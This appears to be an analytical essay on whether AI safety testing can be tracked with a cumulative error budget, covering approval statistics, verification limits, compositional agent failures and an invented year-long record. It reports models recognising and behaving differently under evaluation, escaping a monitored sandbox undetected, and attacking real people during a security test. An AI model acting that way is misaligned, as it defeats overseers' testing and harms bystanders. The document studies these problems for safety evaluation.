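Their approval rule estimates these quantities, allows for sampling error and accepts an edit only if the guaranteed gain is positive. If the error probabilities of all steps add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the total gain is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at the accepted steps. Developers can therefore keep a running total of guaranteed gains alongside the error budget.

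This safety margin can block real improvements. The rule counts the full permitted change on working tasks as a loss, even if the edit improves them. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks and has a five-point allowance, the rule can't approve any edit once the score reaches 95.5%. Cai and colleagues describe another rule that measures actual losses and can go beyond this ceiling, but confirming ever smaller gains takes more and more evaluations.

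Lack of evidence was already a problem in their experiment with data-science programming tasks. About a third of 288 proposed outputs appeared to meet the improvement target in repeated extra tests, but the original validation, with 48 tasks in each of four settings, had approved only two.

### Harm that the error budget doesn't count

An error budget counts every false acceptance equally, whether the update does nothing or makes the model explain how to build a weapon. Most of these guarantees also concern average scores, which may barely change when a very rare failure becomes much more common. A company can reserve separate tests for the worst harms, but ruling out rare failures takes thousands of trials without a failure. Returning to the old version doesn't always repair the damage either because, as Lonkar points out, it can't undo actions that an agent has already taken in the outside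 world.

The guarantee also covers only what the tests measure, so OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o could have passed under a perfectly managed error budget. A biased judge causes a similar problem. An update may change the style of the answers in a way that leads an automatic judge to rate them as safer than they are, and adding test requests would not correct this bias. Lonkar proposes checking the judge against a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, on a separate sample for every candidate. This adds to the cost of each update, and the result still depends on the accuracy of the trusted procedure.

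Conditions can also change after a test. Feng and colleagues simulated a case where the ranking of old and new versions kept shifting. Their policy for limiting bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a manufacturer that never updated. Candidates that were worse on average had looked better at particular moments.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a different guarantee for such cases. The method learns from incoming patient data how readily to approve updates, and the program may decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty. The average loss then stays below that penalty plus a small tolerance, even if the available updates are bad. But this limits average loss, not the chance of approving a bad update, and it assumes a known limit on how quickly conditions change. For a chat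 assistant, a new jailbreak that spreads online within a day could break that assumption.

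## Must a finite error budget bring improvement to a halt?

To stay within a fixed error budget, a company that keeps updating its model for years has to test the updates at ever stricter levels. With a 5% budget and a level of $0.05/[k(k+1)]$ for test $k$, the tenth test must use a level of about 0.045%.

Stricter levels require stronger evidence, so if the number of test items stays the same, the tests reject more and more real improvements. Statisticians call this way of dividing a budget *alpha-spending*. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* that the chance of detecting a real effect with this method tends to zero over a long series of tests. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls the stage at which almost nothing can pass *alpha-death*.

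Wu and colleagues calculated this loss for the Statistical Gödel Machine, their approval procedure with a lifetime error budget. They assumed that a candidate wins 55% of its comparisons with the current version and loses 45%, and that each test uses at most 512 comparisons. The table gives the *power*, the probability that this real improvement passes.

| Test | Error level | Power of their test | Highest power of any test |
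|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% test | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st under the budget | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of this loss of power comes from their betting test, whose fixed bet suits larger gains. But even the best possible test loses power almost as steeply. By the tenth test, no method limited to 512 comparisons could detect more than about one in seven of these improvements.

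### Scrivens's impossibility theorem

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that this loss of power is fatal for a broad class of approval rules. At step $n$, a system proposes a change to itself and a gate accepts or rejects it. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe update, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions for safe self-improvement:

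$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The first condition keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite even if every proposal is unsafe. The second rules out a gate that eventually rejects everything.

The gate sees only some measurements of each update, such as test scores. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so any measurement that a safe update can produce could also come from an unsafe one. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of the measurements for safe and unsafe updates, and $A_n$ the set of measurements that the gate accepts. Then

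$$\mathrm{TPR}_n = \int_{A_n} \frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\, dP^- \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

The inequality comes from Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product. The constant $C$ depends on the Rényi divergence between the two distributions, which privacy researchers also use to account for repeated queries.

Suppose $\delta_n = 1/n^2$ and the bound holds with $\beta = 3/4$. The true positive rate is then at most $C/n^{1.5}$, which has a finite sum over $n$, so the expected number of safe updates the gate accepts is finite, even if it runs forever. The same argument works for any schedule that falls like $1/n^p$ with $p > 1$, such as $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, provided the divergence is finite at a high enough order.

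The argument for a halt doesn't work for schedules that fall more slowly, such as $\delta_n$ proportional to $1/(n \ln^2 n)$. These levels also have a finite sum, but raising them to a power below 1 makes the sum infinite, so the bound no longer forces a halt. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier may then meet both conditions. It does if the measurements follow two normal distributions one standard deviation apart. The true positive rate then exceeds $\delta_n$ by a factor that grows roughly like $e^{\sqrt{2\ln n}}$ and eventually outgrows $\ln^2 n$. The schedule in SEA, Sengupta's system for agents that edit their own tools, falls at this slower rate.

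Even so, acceptances can be extremely rare in practice. For $N$ updates and a total budget $B$, Scrivens shows that the best plan is to divide the budget equally. If the measurements are normally distributed with equal spread, and the averages for safe and unsafe updates are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the expected number of safe updates accepted is at most

$$U^*(N, B) = N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big),$$

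where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a million updates, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1. Each update gets an error level of one in a million, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.000001)$ is −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and $\Phi(-3.75)$ is about 0.000087. The gate would therefore accept about 87 updates even if all million were safe. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a formal verifier that accepts half of them.

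A budget of 1 is also generous, since it allows one unsafe update to be accepted on average if every proposal is unsafe. With a budget of 0.05, the maximum falls to about eight safe updates in a million.

### What more evidence can buy

This calculation keeps the separation at 1 for all million updates, but a developer can often increase it. If the measurement is an average over independent test items, its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. With 36 times as many items, the separation rises from 1 to 6. With the same error budget, the gate then accepts $\Phi(-4.75 + 6)$ of the safe updates, or about 894,000 out of a million.

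The theorem still holds, but it applies only to evidence of fixed strength. Scrivens's extension to changing conditions likewise requires the Rényi divergence to stay below a fixed limit. For normally distributed measurements, the divergence is proportional to $\Delta^2$, and therefore to the number of test items, so it eventually exceeds any fixed limit if a developer keeps enlarging the tests.

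Wu and colleagues make the same assumption explicit in their own theorem. If no test result can be more than $C$ times as probable under a real improvement as under no improvement, the expected number of acceptances over an infinite future is at most $C$ times the total budget. For 512 win-or-lose comparisons, $C$ can be as large as $2^{512}$, so with a 5% budget the limit has 153 digits. Acceptances must eventually end, but the limit is too large to help estimate when, and the theorem doesn't apply if the tests can keep growing.

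The tests don't have to grow very fast. For paired comparisons whose results lie between −1 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a real improvement of average size $\mu$ passes with probability at least $1 - \beta$ if the number of pairs exceeds

$$n = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance of missing the improvement, not Hölder's exponent. For an improvement of 0.02, such as a two-point fall in the attack success rate, the factor $2/\mu^2$ is 5,000. With the first test's level of 2.5% and a power of 90%, the two square roots are 1.92 and 1.52. Their sum squared is 11.8, so about 59,000 pairs are enough.

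| Test | Error level | Sufficient number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 40 | 59,000 |
| 10th | 1 in 2,200 | 92,000 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 20 million | 158,000 |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 20 trillion | 249,000 |

The error level falls by a factor of 500,000 between the first test and the thousandth, but the number of pairs needed per test less than triples because it depends on the logarithm of the level. A thousand such tests would need about 144 million pairs in total, compared with 53 million for separate 5% tests. That is a lot more data, but it doesn't force improvement to stop.

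This formula can also be very conservative, because it allows for far more random variation than there is when most pairs tie. Suppose an update cuts the attack success rate from 4% to 2% without causing any new failures. An exact test would then need only about 460 requests if it were the first in the sequence, 830 if it were the tenth and 1,580 if it were the thousandth. A safety team may still struggle to supply that many, since every test needs fresh requests.

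The size of the improvements matters more than the budget. If an update lowers the attack success rate by one point instead of two, every figure in the table quadruples. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the expected number of test runs must rise at least tenfold when the gap to a perfect score shrinks tenfold. The sample sizes for their own method rise roughly a hundredfold. Their lower bound holds for a single approval test at a fixed error level, so separate 5% tests would slow down in the same way.

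### Earning budget back

A company can also avoid ever stricter tests by restoring part of the budget after each success, a method known as *alpha-investing*. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives this rule for the budget $W_j$ left after test $j$:

$$W_j = \begin{cases} W_{j-1} - \dfrac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j} & \text{if the update fails the test,} \\[2ex] W_{j-1} + \omega & \text{if it passes.} \end{cases}$$

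The reward $\omega$ can't exceed the overall error rate the company has chosen. Suppose that rate is 5%, and the company starts with a budget of 5% and tests an update at the 1% level. If the update fails, the budget falls to about 4%. If it passes, the budget can rise to 10%. Robertson and colleagues explain that the test levels don't have to shrink towards zero as long as updates keep passing. Feng and colleagues used alpha-investing in their approval policies for medical software.

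However, alpha-investing limits the expected share of approvals that are false, not the chance of ever making a false approval. At 5%, a company that approves 1,000 updates could make about 50 false approvals and stay within the limit. One dangerous update would also fit within the limit if the company approved it alongside nineteen easily proven improvements to the model's style. Robertson and colleagues describe stricter versions that limit the chance of the false share ever exceeding a threshold, but these still don't account for how much harm a false approval causes. This may be acceptable for routine changes, but it is a poor rule for updates that could cause a disaster.

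### Formal verification

Scrivens prefers to avoid this halt by replacing statistical tests with proofs. The simplest version starts from a system known to be safe with some margin $m$, for example a robot that never comes closer than $m$ to an obstacle. It also needs a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which means that if the weights move by a distance $d$, the robot's path moves by at most $Ld$. Every set of weights within $m/L$ of the original is therefore safe, and the gate accepts any update that keeps the weights within that distance.

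Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this approach bounds how much of the margin each update can use. An update of size $d$ uses at most $Ld$, and these bounds add up over a series of updates, as epsilons do in basic composition. When the margin runs out, the developer has to verify the current system again and define a new ball around it.

Scrivens tested both kinds of gate in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). The main system was a neural network with 240 weights that steered a simulated robot past three obstacles. None of the eighteen classifier set-ups for telling safe random changes from unsafe ones met the two conditions. One network that fitted its training data perfectly still made at least 52 false acceptances. But most of the classifiers ran at a roughly constant error rate, so their total error was bound to grow without limit.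 These experiments therefore don't test what happens when a developer tightens the level over time and collects more evidence.

The ball gate accepted all 500 updates it was given, and all were safe, but these updates were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. Scrivens estimates that the ball gate would accept fewer than one in a million updates at the classifiers' scale.

The guarantee also depends on a valid Lipschitz constant. For a controller with 17,408 weights, sampling gave a constant of 8.5, but the proven bound was 6,533. Using the proven bound shrank the safe radius from 0.024 to 0.00003. When Scrivens relied on sampled constants in an experiment with a simulated robot arm and obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks in one of five runs.

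Sampling is even riskier for language models. For GPT-2, Scrivens estimated the constant by changing 147,456 trainable weights in 100 random directions, then multiplied the result by five for safety. But if the safety measure changes linearly with the weights, the steepest direction is 384 times (the square root of 147,456) as steep as a typical random one. The estimate could then be more than 20 times too small, even with the safety factor. Fine-tuning follows gradients, so it is much more likely than random changes to move the weights in a steep direction.

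In a larger test, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. The ball gate accepted 158 steps by distance alone. The other 42 led to a check with ten adversarial prompts, which the model always passed. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was still failing at the end. The ball can only extend the safety established at its centre, which here was judged using a short list of prompts.

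Proven constants for language models may be too large to be useful. A change in one layer passes through all the later layers, so bounding its effect means multiplying their constants together. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 predicted text with 21% accuracy. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model, the bound had to rise to $10^{264}$. This bounds the effect of changing the input rather than the weights, but a constant of this size in the later layers would shrink the safe ball to practically nothing.

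A proof for a chat model would also need an exact definition of a harmful answer, and it would have to cover every prompt users might send, whereas the robot only had to be safe on 100 fixed routes. The proof would need a safe starting point too, but the company's model already gives harmful answers to 4% of the test requests, so there is no margin to extend. A more modest goal would be to prove a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much an update can raise any output's log-probability. This would not require a definition of harm, but no such limit is known for ordinary fine-tuning.

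Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if updates may be arbitrary programs. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that demands a formal proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones. That alone doesn't bring improvement to a halt, because the gate may still accept infinitely many other good updates.

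A gate can avoid this problem by scoring updates under a time limit, since it can then compute every score exactly. But Moser and colleagues show that true performance can fall while this score rises. Suppose a program solves 20 tasks correctly but always exceeds the time limit, so its score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but makes it fail another. After ten updates, its score is 10, but it can solve only 10 of the 20 tasks. As with bio-creep, an error budget would record no errors. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks.

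## Where does the comparison with privacy break down?

Privacy accounting can guarantee a limit on total privacy loss only because every step meets a few conditions. The table shows which of these conditions hold for the four processes a company repeats on its model.

| Condition | Test reuse | Update approval | Fine-tuning | Deployment queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known worst-case bound | Yes: one of $n$ items changes a score by at most $1/n$ | Yes: the error level of each test | No, for ordinary fine-tuning | No useful bound on the risk of one query |
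| Enforceable | Yes, with noise or limited feedback | Yes, by refusing updates that don't pass | Only for tiny changes around a proven safe model | The company can cap the number of queries, but not the risk of each |
| Holds for adaptive steps | Yes, with a suitable theorem | Yes, if each test stays valid given the history | No: the loss depends on earlier updates | Only if the bound covers the worst prompt an attacker could find |
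| Nothing later adds to the total | Yes, unless test items leak | Yes for false acceptances, no for the harm they cause | No: later changes can make an old one dangerous | No: people can reuse and spread a harmful answer |

Theorems hold for the totals in the first two columns. One total limits the error in a score and the other limits the chance of approving an update that misses the standard, so neither is an amount of harm.

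A company that fine-tunes a model with differential privacy might mistakenly quote the epsilon as a safety figure. That epsilon limits how far one training conversation can shift the model. At an epsilon of 1 per conversation, 10,000 conversations together could multiply the probability of an output by up to $e^{10{,}000}$, so the epsilon puts no meaningful limit on their combined effect.

### Safe updates that are unsafe together

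Fine-tuning losses depend on the order of the tasks, so a figure measured for one update alone can be badly wrong. The problem can be more severe for updates to an AI agent, where two updates can each have a measured loss of zero but cause a violation when both are present.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that follows the rule that anyone in an authorised group may use any bank account on a list. An update to the agent's prompt adds Bob to the group, and an update to its memory adds a new account to the list. Bob can use the new account only after both updates, because he must be in the group and the account must be on the list.

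The researchers looked for such failures in agents that revise their own memory, prompts, skills and tools while the language model (here Qwen3-32B) stays the same. Published methods generated the updates from ordinary tasks, without an attacker. For each user request and each pair of updates to different components, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both.

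A case was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three set-ups and could still do the task with either update alone. The case counted as a failure if the agent then broke a safety rule with both updates in place. The researchers confirmed the violation from the agent's actions, such as its tool calls, rather than from a safety label alone. For three updates, they ran all eight combinations, and the seven with fewer than three updates had to be acceptable.

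| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Eligible triples | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | not tested | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Total | 1,411 | 43 | 716 | 18 |

These rates don't show how common the problem is in deployed agents, and Zhang and colleagues didn't set out to measure that. The AgentDojo cases all come from 60 versions of one refund task, combined with one memory update, nine prompt updates and one new tool, so the 22 failures are far from independent. The 18.2% rate comes from two failures in eleven cases.

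Even one such failure is enough to defeat a budget that adds up single-update scores. Let $f$ be 1 if the agent breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, with the two digits showing which updates are present. The part of the result that the single scores leave out is

$$f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00) = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1.$$

Even a more elaborate formula could not use single-update results to distinguish the 43 unsafe pairs from the 1,368 eligible pairs that stayed safe, because those results were the same for both groups. For the 18 triples, even testing every pair would have given no warning.

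Answers can interact like this in privacy too, as when two average salaries together revealed Rick's pay, but noise keeps the bound on each answer valid whatever the others reveal. An equivalent bound for the prompt update would have to hold for every possible memory and set of tools. Adding Bob to the group would fail this requirement because some possible memory makes it unsafe, and so would almost any update that gives anyone a permission. Zhang and colleagues tested single updates in only one context, the original agent.

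Testing the whole agent after each update avoids the false sum, but it catches an interaction only if a test request happens to trigger it. Checking every combination soon takes many tests. With ten versions each of the memory, the prompt and the tools, there are 1,300 combinations of two or three components, and one more version of any component adds 120.

Two theoretical papers show that this extends beyond a few benchmarks. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither could reach alone whenever some step needs an ability from each. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one ability at once, though these were ordinary dependencies, not safety failures.

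*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe. Suppose agent A is safe with D, and C is safe with B, but A is unsafe with B. The two safe pairs put all four agents on the list, so it wrongly approves A with B.

### Tests that the model recognises

A language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a record in a database stays the same whether or not anyone is querying it. Privacy accounting doesn't allow for this change in behavior.

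The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

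A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In its own audit, Anthropic looked for a stronger sign, internal evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found it in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

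Other experiments on the effect have had mixed results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while introducing thoughts of a test reduced it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A company therefore can't account for models recognising tests by adding a fixed allowance to every score.

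The effect can also change from one version to the next, which is worse for a running total. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Without the line, version 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%, an improvement of 23 points. With the line, the figures were 53% and 7%, an improvement of 46 points. A company that used only the labelled test would have recorded twice as much progress as one that used only the unlabelled test. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

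Adding noise to the scores doesn't repair any of this. Let $r_{\text{test}}$ be the true rate of harmful answers on requests like those in the test, and $r_{\text{use}}$ the rate in real use. The error in a score then has two parts:

$$\text{score} - r_{\text{use}} = (\text{score} - r_{\text{test}}) + (r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{use}}).$$

Adding noise to test scores helps keep developers from fitting a model to particular test items, but it doesn't correct for a model that behaves better on requests that look like tests. If a model gives harmful answers to 4% of requests that look like tests and to 9% of similar requests from users, noisy scores will scatter around 4%. Fresh requests that look like tests will also give about 4%, and using more of them will only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

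Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the second part can be. Take two models that behave identically except when a certain feature is present, where one is safe and the other always causes harm. Suppose the feature occurs in a share $q$ of test requests and a larger share $d$ of real ones. From $m$ test requests, any estimate of the harm in real use has an expected error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

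$$\frac{d}{4}(1 - q)^m.$$

If the feature is present in half of real requests but only one in 10,000 test requests, a test with 500 requests leaves an error of at least 12 points. If the feature never occurs in tests, the error is at least 12.5 points, however many requests the company adds. Srivastava constructed this as a worst case, and it doesn't show that current models behave this way.

More realistic tests do help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulated ordinary use of GPT-5.2 and measured signs of test recognition in three ways. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than in traditional tests. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that some recognition may be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in practice,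 so a model can tell from the task itself that it is being tested. A model's silence isn't reassuring either, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out.

A company could count incidents in real use instead, but then the total depends on what its monitors detect. AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, with the model's safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

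### Selecting on a test and training on it

The theorems on test reuse suit a developer who trains several models and uses their scores to choose one. But engineers who find a harmful answer usually add the request that produced it, with a proper refusal, to the next round of training.

Suppose the company's January version fails 20 of the 500 requests, and the engineers train the next version on those 20. If the model learns to refuse only those requests, it will score 0% while its true attack success rate is still 4%. The other 480 requests won't expose the problem, because the January version already passed them. If the model instead learns to refuse that whole type of request, it will also score 0%, but its true rate will have fallen and the company will have done the right thing.

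Giving engineers the test items is like publishing the records in a private dataset, and no finite epsilon covers that. The description-length bound still applies, but the wording of the engineers' requests must be included in the count. If the 20 requests take 2,000 bits to write down, a perfect score on all 500 items rules out only true failure rates above about 94%. By comparison, choosing the best of twelve candidates five times takes only 18 bits.

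A budget that records "one use of the test" both for training on a model's failures and for choosing a model by its score would be badly misleading. It also omits the fact that training on failures may make the model safer even as it ruins the test, whereas choosing by score only picks among existing models.

### Severity and changing conditions

Differential privacy doesn't need to know how bad each output would be for Alice. Its bound covers every output separately, so it also covers any weighting of them. If $c(y)$ is the cost to her of output $y$, and $\delta = 0$, then

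$$\mathbb{E}[c(y) \mid D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}[c(y) \mid D'].$$

With an epsilon of 0.1, taking part raises a person's expected harm by at most about 10.5%, whether the harm is mild embarrassment or the loss of a job.

An attack success rate, by contrast, doesn't account for how harmful each failure is. Two models can both fail 20 of 500 requests, one by writing 20 phishing emails and the other by writing 19 and explaining how to make a nerve agent. Weighting failures by harm would separate the two models, but it would also make the total depend on the rarest events. Suppose the company gives phishing a weight of 1 and nerve agents a weight of a million. A 4% failure rate on phishing adds 0.04 to the expected harm per request. For nerve agents, 3,000 trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of one in 1,000, which could add as much as 1,000. The upper limit on the total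 then mainly reflects how many trials the company ran.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) critiques Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the abilities needed for scheming. It says systems that could cause severe harm are usually required to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure, or six million tests of 500 requests each. The reviewers conclude that testing a model only from the outside can't provide this level of assurance.

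A safety score can also go out of date without any change to the model. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow. The same car has a different risk if its driver moves to a snowy region. By contrast, once a data holder has published a noisy count, the bound on what that count reveals about Alice never expires, even if attackers later gain better computers or more information.

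The measuring instrument may also change. Gong and colleagues warn that revising an automatic judge using outputs it selected earlier can reinforce its blind spots. Each new model may then score well partly because it suits the judge used to select earlier models.

### Is a budget without a theorem worth keeping?

Privacy budgets are imprecise too, so imprecision alone is not a good reason to reject a rough safety budget. Even the better standard methods overstated the privacy loss from 100 randomised responses by about a quarter, and a limit that renews daily, such as Apple's, can be too loose to guarantee much privacy.

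A valid privacy bound can overstate the true loss but, except with small probability $\delta$, can't understate it. A safety total can be wrong in either direction. Adding up single-task losses overestimated the damage in the fine-tuning experiments on Llama, but underestimated it for the 43 unsafe pairs that Zhang and colleagues found, where the sum was zero.

A better defence is that a count can be useful without measuring harm. Car owners change the oil after a certain distance, although distance is only a rough guide to the oil's condition. Similarly, a company could draw fresh test requests after every twenty candidates, or re-examine a whole agent after every ten changes to its memory. If the count is a poor guide, the company runs some tests too early and others too late, but the decision to release still depends on the tests.

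The experiments on agents give this approach some support. One existing method, SHE, re-evaluates the whole agent when it changes. It prevented 31 of the 43 pairwise failures without any theorem about how risks add up, but it needed 260 to 1,200 extra test runs per update. Zhang and colleagues' monitor, which checks known and suspected combinations as the agent works, prevented 40 and ran its safety check on between a fifth and a third of the agent's actions.

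A count adds little for the company with five updates a year, because the company can examine every release in full. It is more useful for an agent that edits its memory many times a day. Nobody can run 1,200 tests after every edit, so there has to be some rule for when to run them, and a crude count is better than waiting for an incident.

The running total becomes dangerous when a company uses it to justify further updates. Suppose the company allows a total loss of two points a year, and its records show 1.3 points after four updates. A manager could easily read this as room for another 0.7 and approve the fifth update with a lighter test, whereas a company with no total would at least know that it had to check. Tests with 500 requests aren't precise enough to justify the decimal. Even a perfectly measured 1.3 couldn't be used to predict how the fifth update will interact with the other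 four.

Bad results in these tests deserve more trust than good ones. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A harmful answer in a test is therefore a good reason to stop an update, but a clean result from a model that may have recognised the test is a poor reason to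 restore any of the budget.

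## What should a record of spent budget contain?

A record is useful if the company with five updates a year can use it to decide when to test again and when to stop. It needs four separate accounts, because each kind of cumulative risk has its own unit and requires a different response.

| Account | Unit | Limit | Action at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information released by a test set | Bits | 16 per test set | Restrict feedback, then replace the test |
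| Error probability spent on approvals | Percent | 3% for the year | Stop approvals |
| Measured change since the last full evaluation | Percentage points | +0.5 for harmful answers, +3 for refusals of harmless requests | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Expected harmful answers at the planned number of uses | Answers | 1,600 for the year | Test a larger sample or cap use |

These limits and all the company's figures below are invented.

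### One year of the record

In January, the company runs a full evaluation with 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless requests. The model gives harmful answers to 4.0% of the harmful requests and refuses 10.0% of the harmless ones.

For each update, the candidate that does best of twelve on the 500-request test goes on to an approval test with 2,000 fresh harmful requests. The standard is a true attack success rate below 6%, and the candidate passes if it gives at most 92 harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 6% would pass less than 0.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 4% would pass about 92% of the time. Each test therefore uses 0.5 percentage points of the 3% error budget, which covers six tests, one for each of the five planned updates and one spare.

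| Event | Test information (bits) | Approval error | Change: harmful answers / refusals (points) | Expected harmful answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: full evaluation | 0 | 0% | 0 / 0 | 230 |
| February: update 1 passes | 3.6 | 0.5% | −0.1 / +0.6 | 540 |
| May: update 2 fails, runner-up passes | 10.6 | 1.5% | +0.2 / +2.1 | 920 |
| July: update 3 passes after a broken-off test | 14.2 | 2.5% | −0.2 / +3.4 | 1,360 |
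| July: second full evaluation | 14.2 | 2.5% | 0 / 0 | 1,360 |
| October: update 4 passes | 3.6 (new test) | 3.0% | +0.1 / +0.4 | 1,590 |

The engineers learn only which of the 12 candidates won, which is $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6 bits. In May the winner fails its approval test, so they also learn which candidate came second. There are 12 × 11 possible pairs of winner and runner-up, so that round uses 7.0 bits and brings the total to 10.6.

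The company chose a limit of 16 bits based on the accuracy it wants. At 16 bits, a score of 20 harmful answers in 500 still rules out true rates above about 10%. In July the engineers ask which of the twelve candidates passed the phishing test. The answers could release 12 bits and bring the total to 22.6, so the test team refuses and names only the winner. In October even naming the winner would bring the total to 17.8, so the team replaces all 500 requests.

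The approval account runs out in October. The company has released four updates but started six tests, because one candidate failed and one test stopped before it finished. The fifth update has to wait unless it fixes a dangerous flaw. In that case, management can add another 0.5% but must report a total of 3.5%.

The changes in harmful answers are all small enough to be noise, since their standard error is about 0.5 points. A trigger at half a point will therefore sometimes go off by chance, but the company then only has to run an extra evaluation. The 3.4-point rise in refusals is about four standard errors, so it is probably real. The July evaluation found a refusal rate of 13.2%, which confirms most of the rise, and an attack success rate of 3.9%.

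For the last account, the company runs each version on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from past use. If it finds no harmful answers, the failure rate is at most $4.6/3{,}000$ at 99% confidence, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. January's version handles 150,000 uses, which gives

$$150{,}000 \times \frac{4.6}{3{,}000} = 230.$$

The next two versions have clean samples and handle 200,000 and 250,000 uses, which add about 310 and 380 to the total. Update 3 gives one harmful answer in its sample, which raises the 4.6 to 6.6, so its 200,000 uses add 440. Even a clean sample of 3,000 for update 4 would bring the total to 1,670, above the limit, so the company decides before testing to use 4,000 prompts. They produce no harmful answers, and the last 200,000 uses add 230. By the union bound, all five limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, provided users behave as they did before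 and the judge misses no harmful answers.

### Why one total would mislead

Adding July's entries as recorded before the second evaluation gives 14.2 + 2.5 + 3.4 + 1,360, or about 1,380. If the company counted harmful answers in thousands, the total would be about 21, so the choice of unit would determine which account contributes most to the total.

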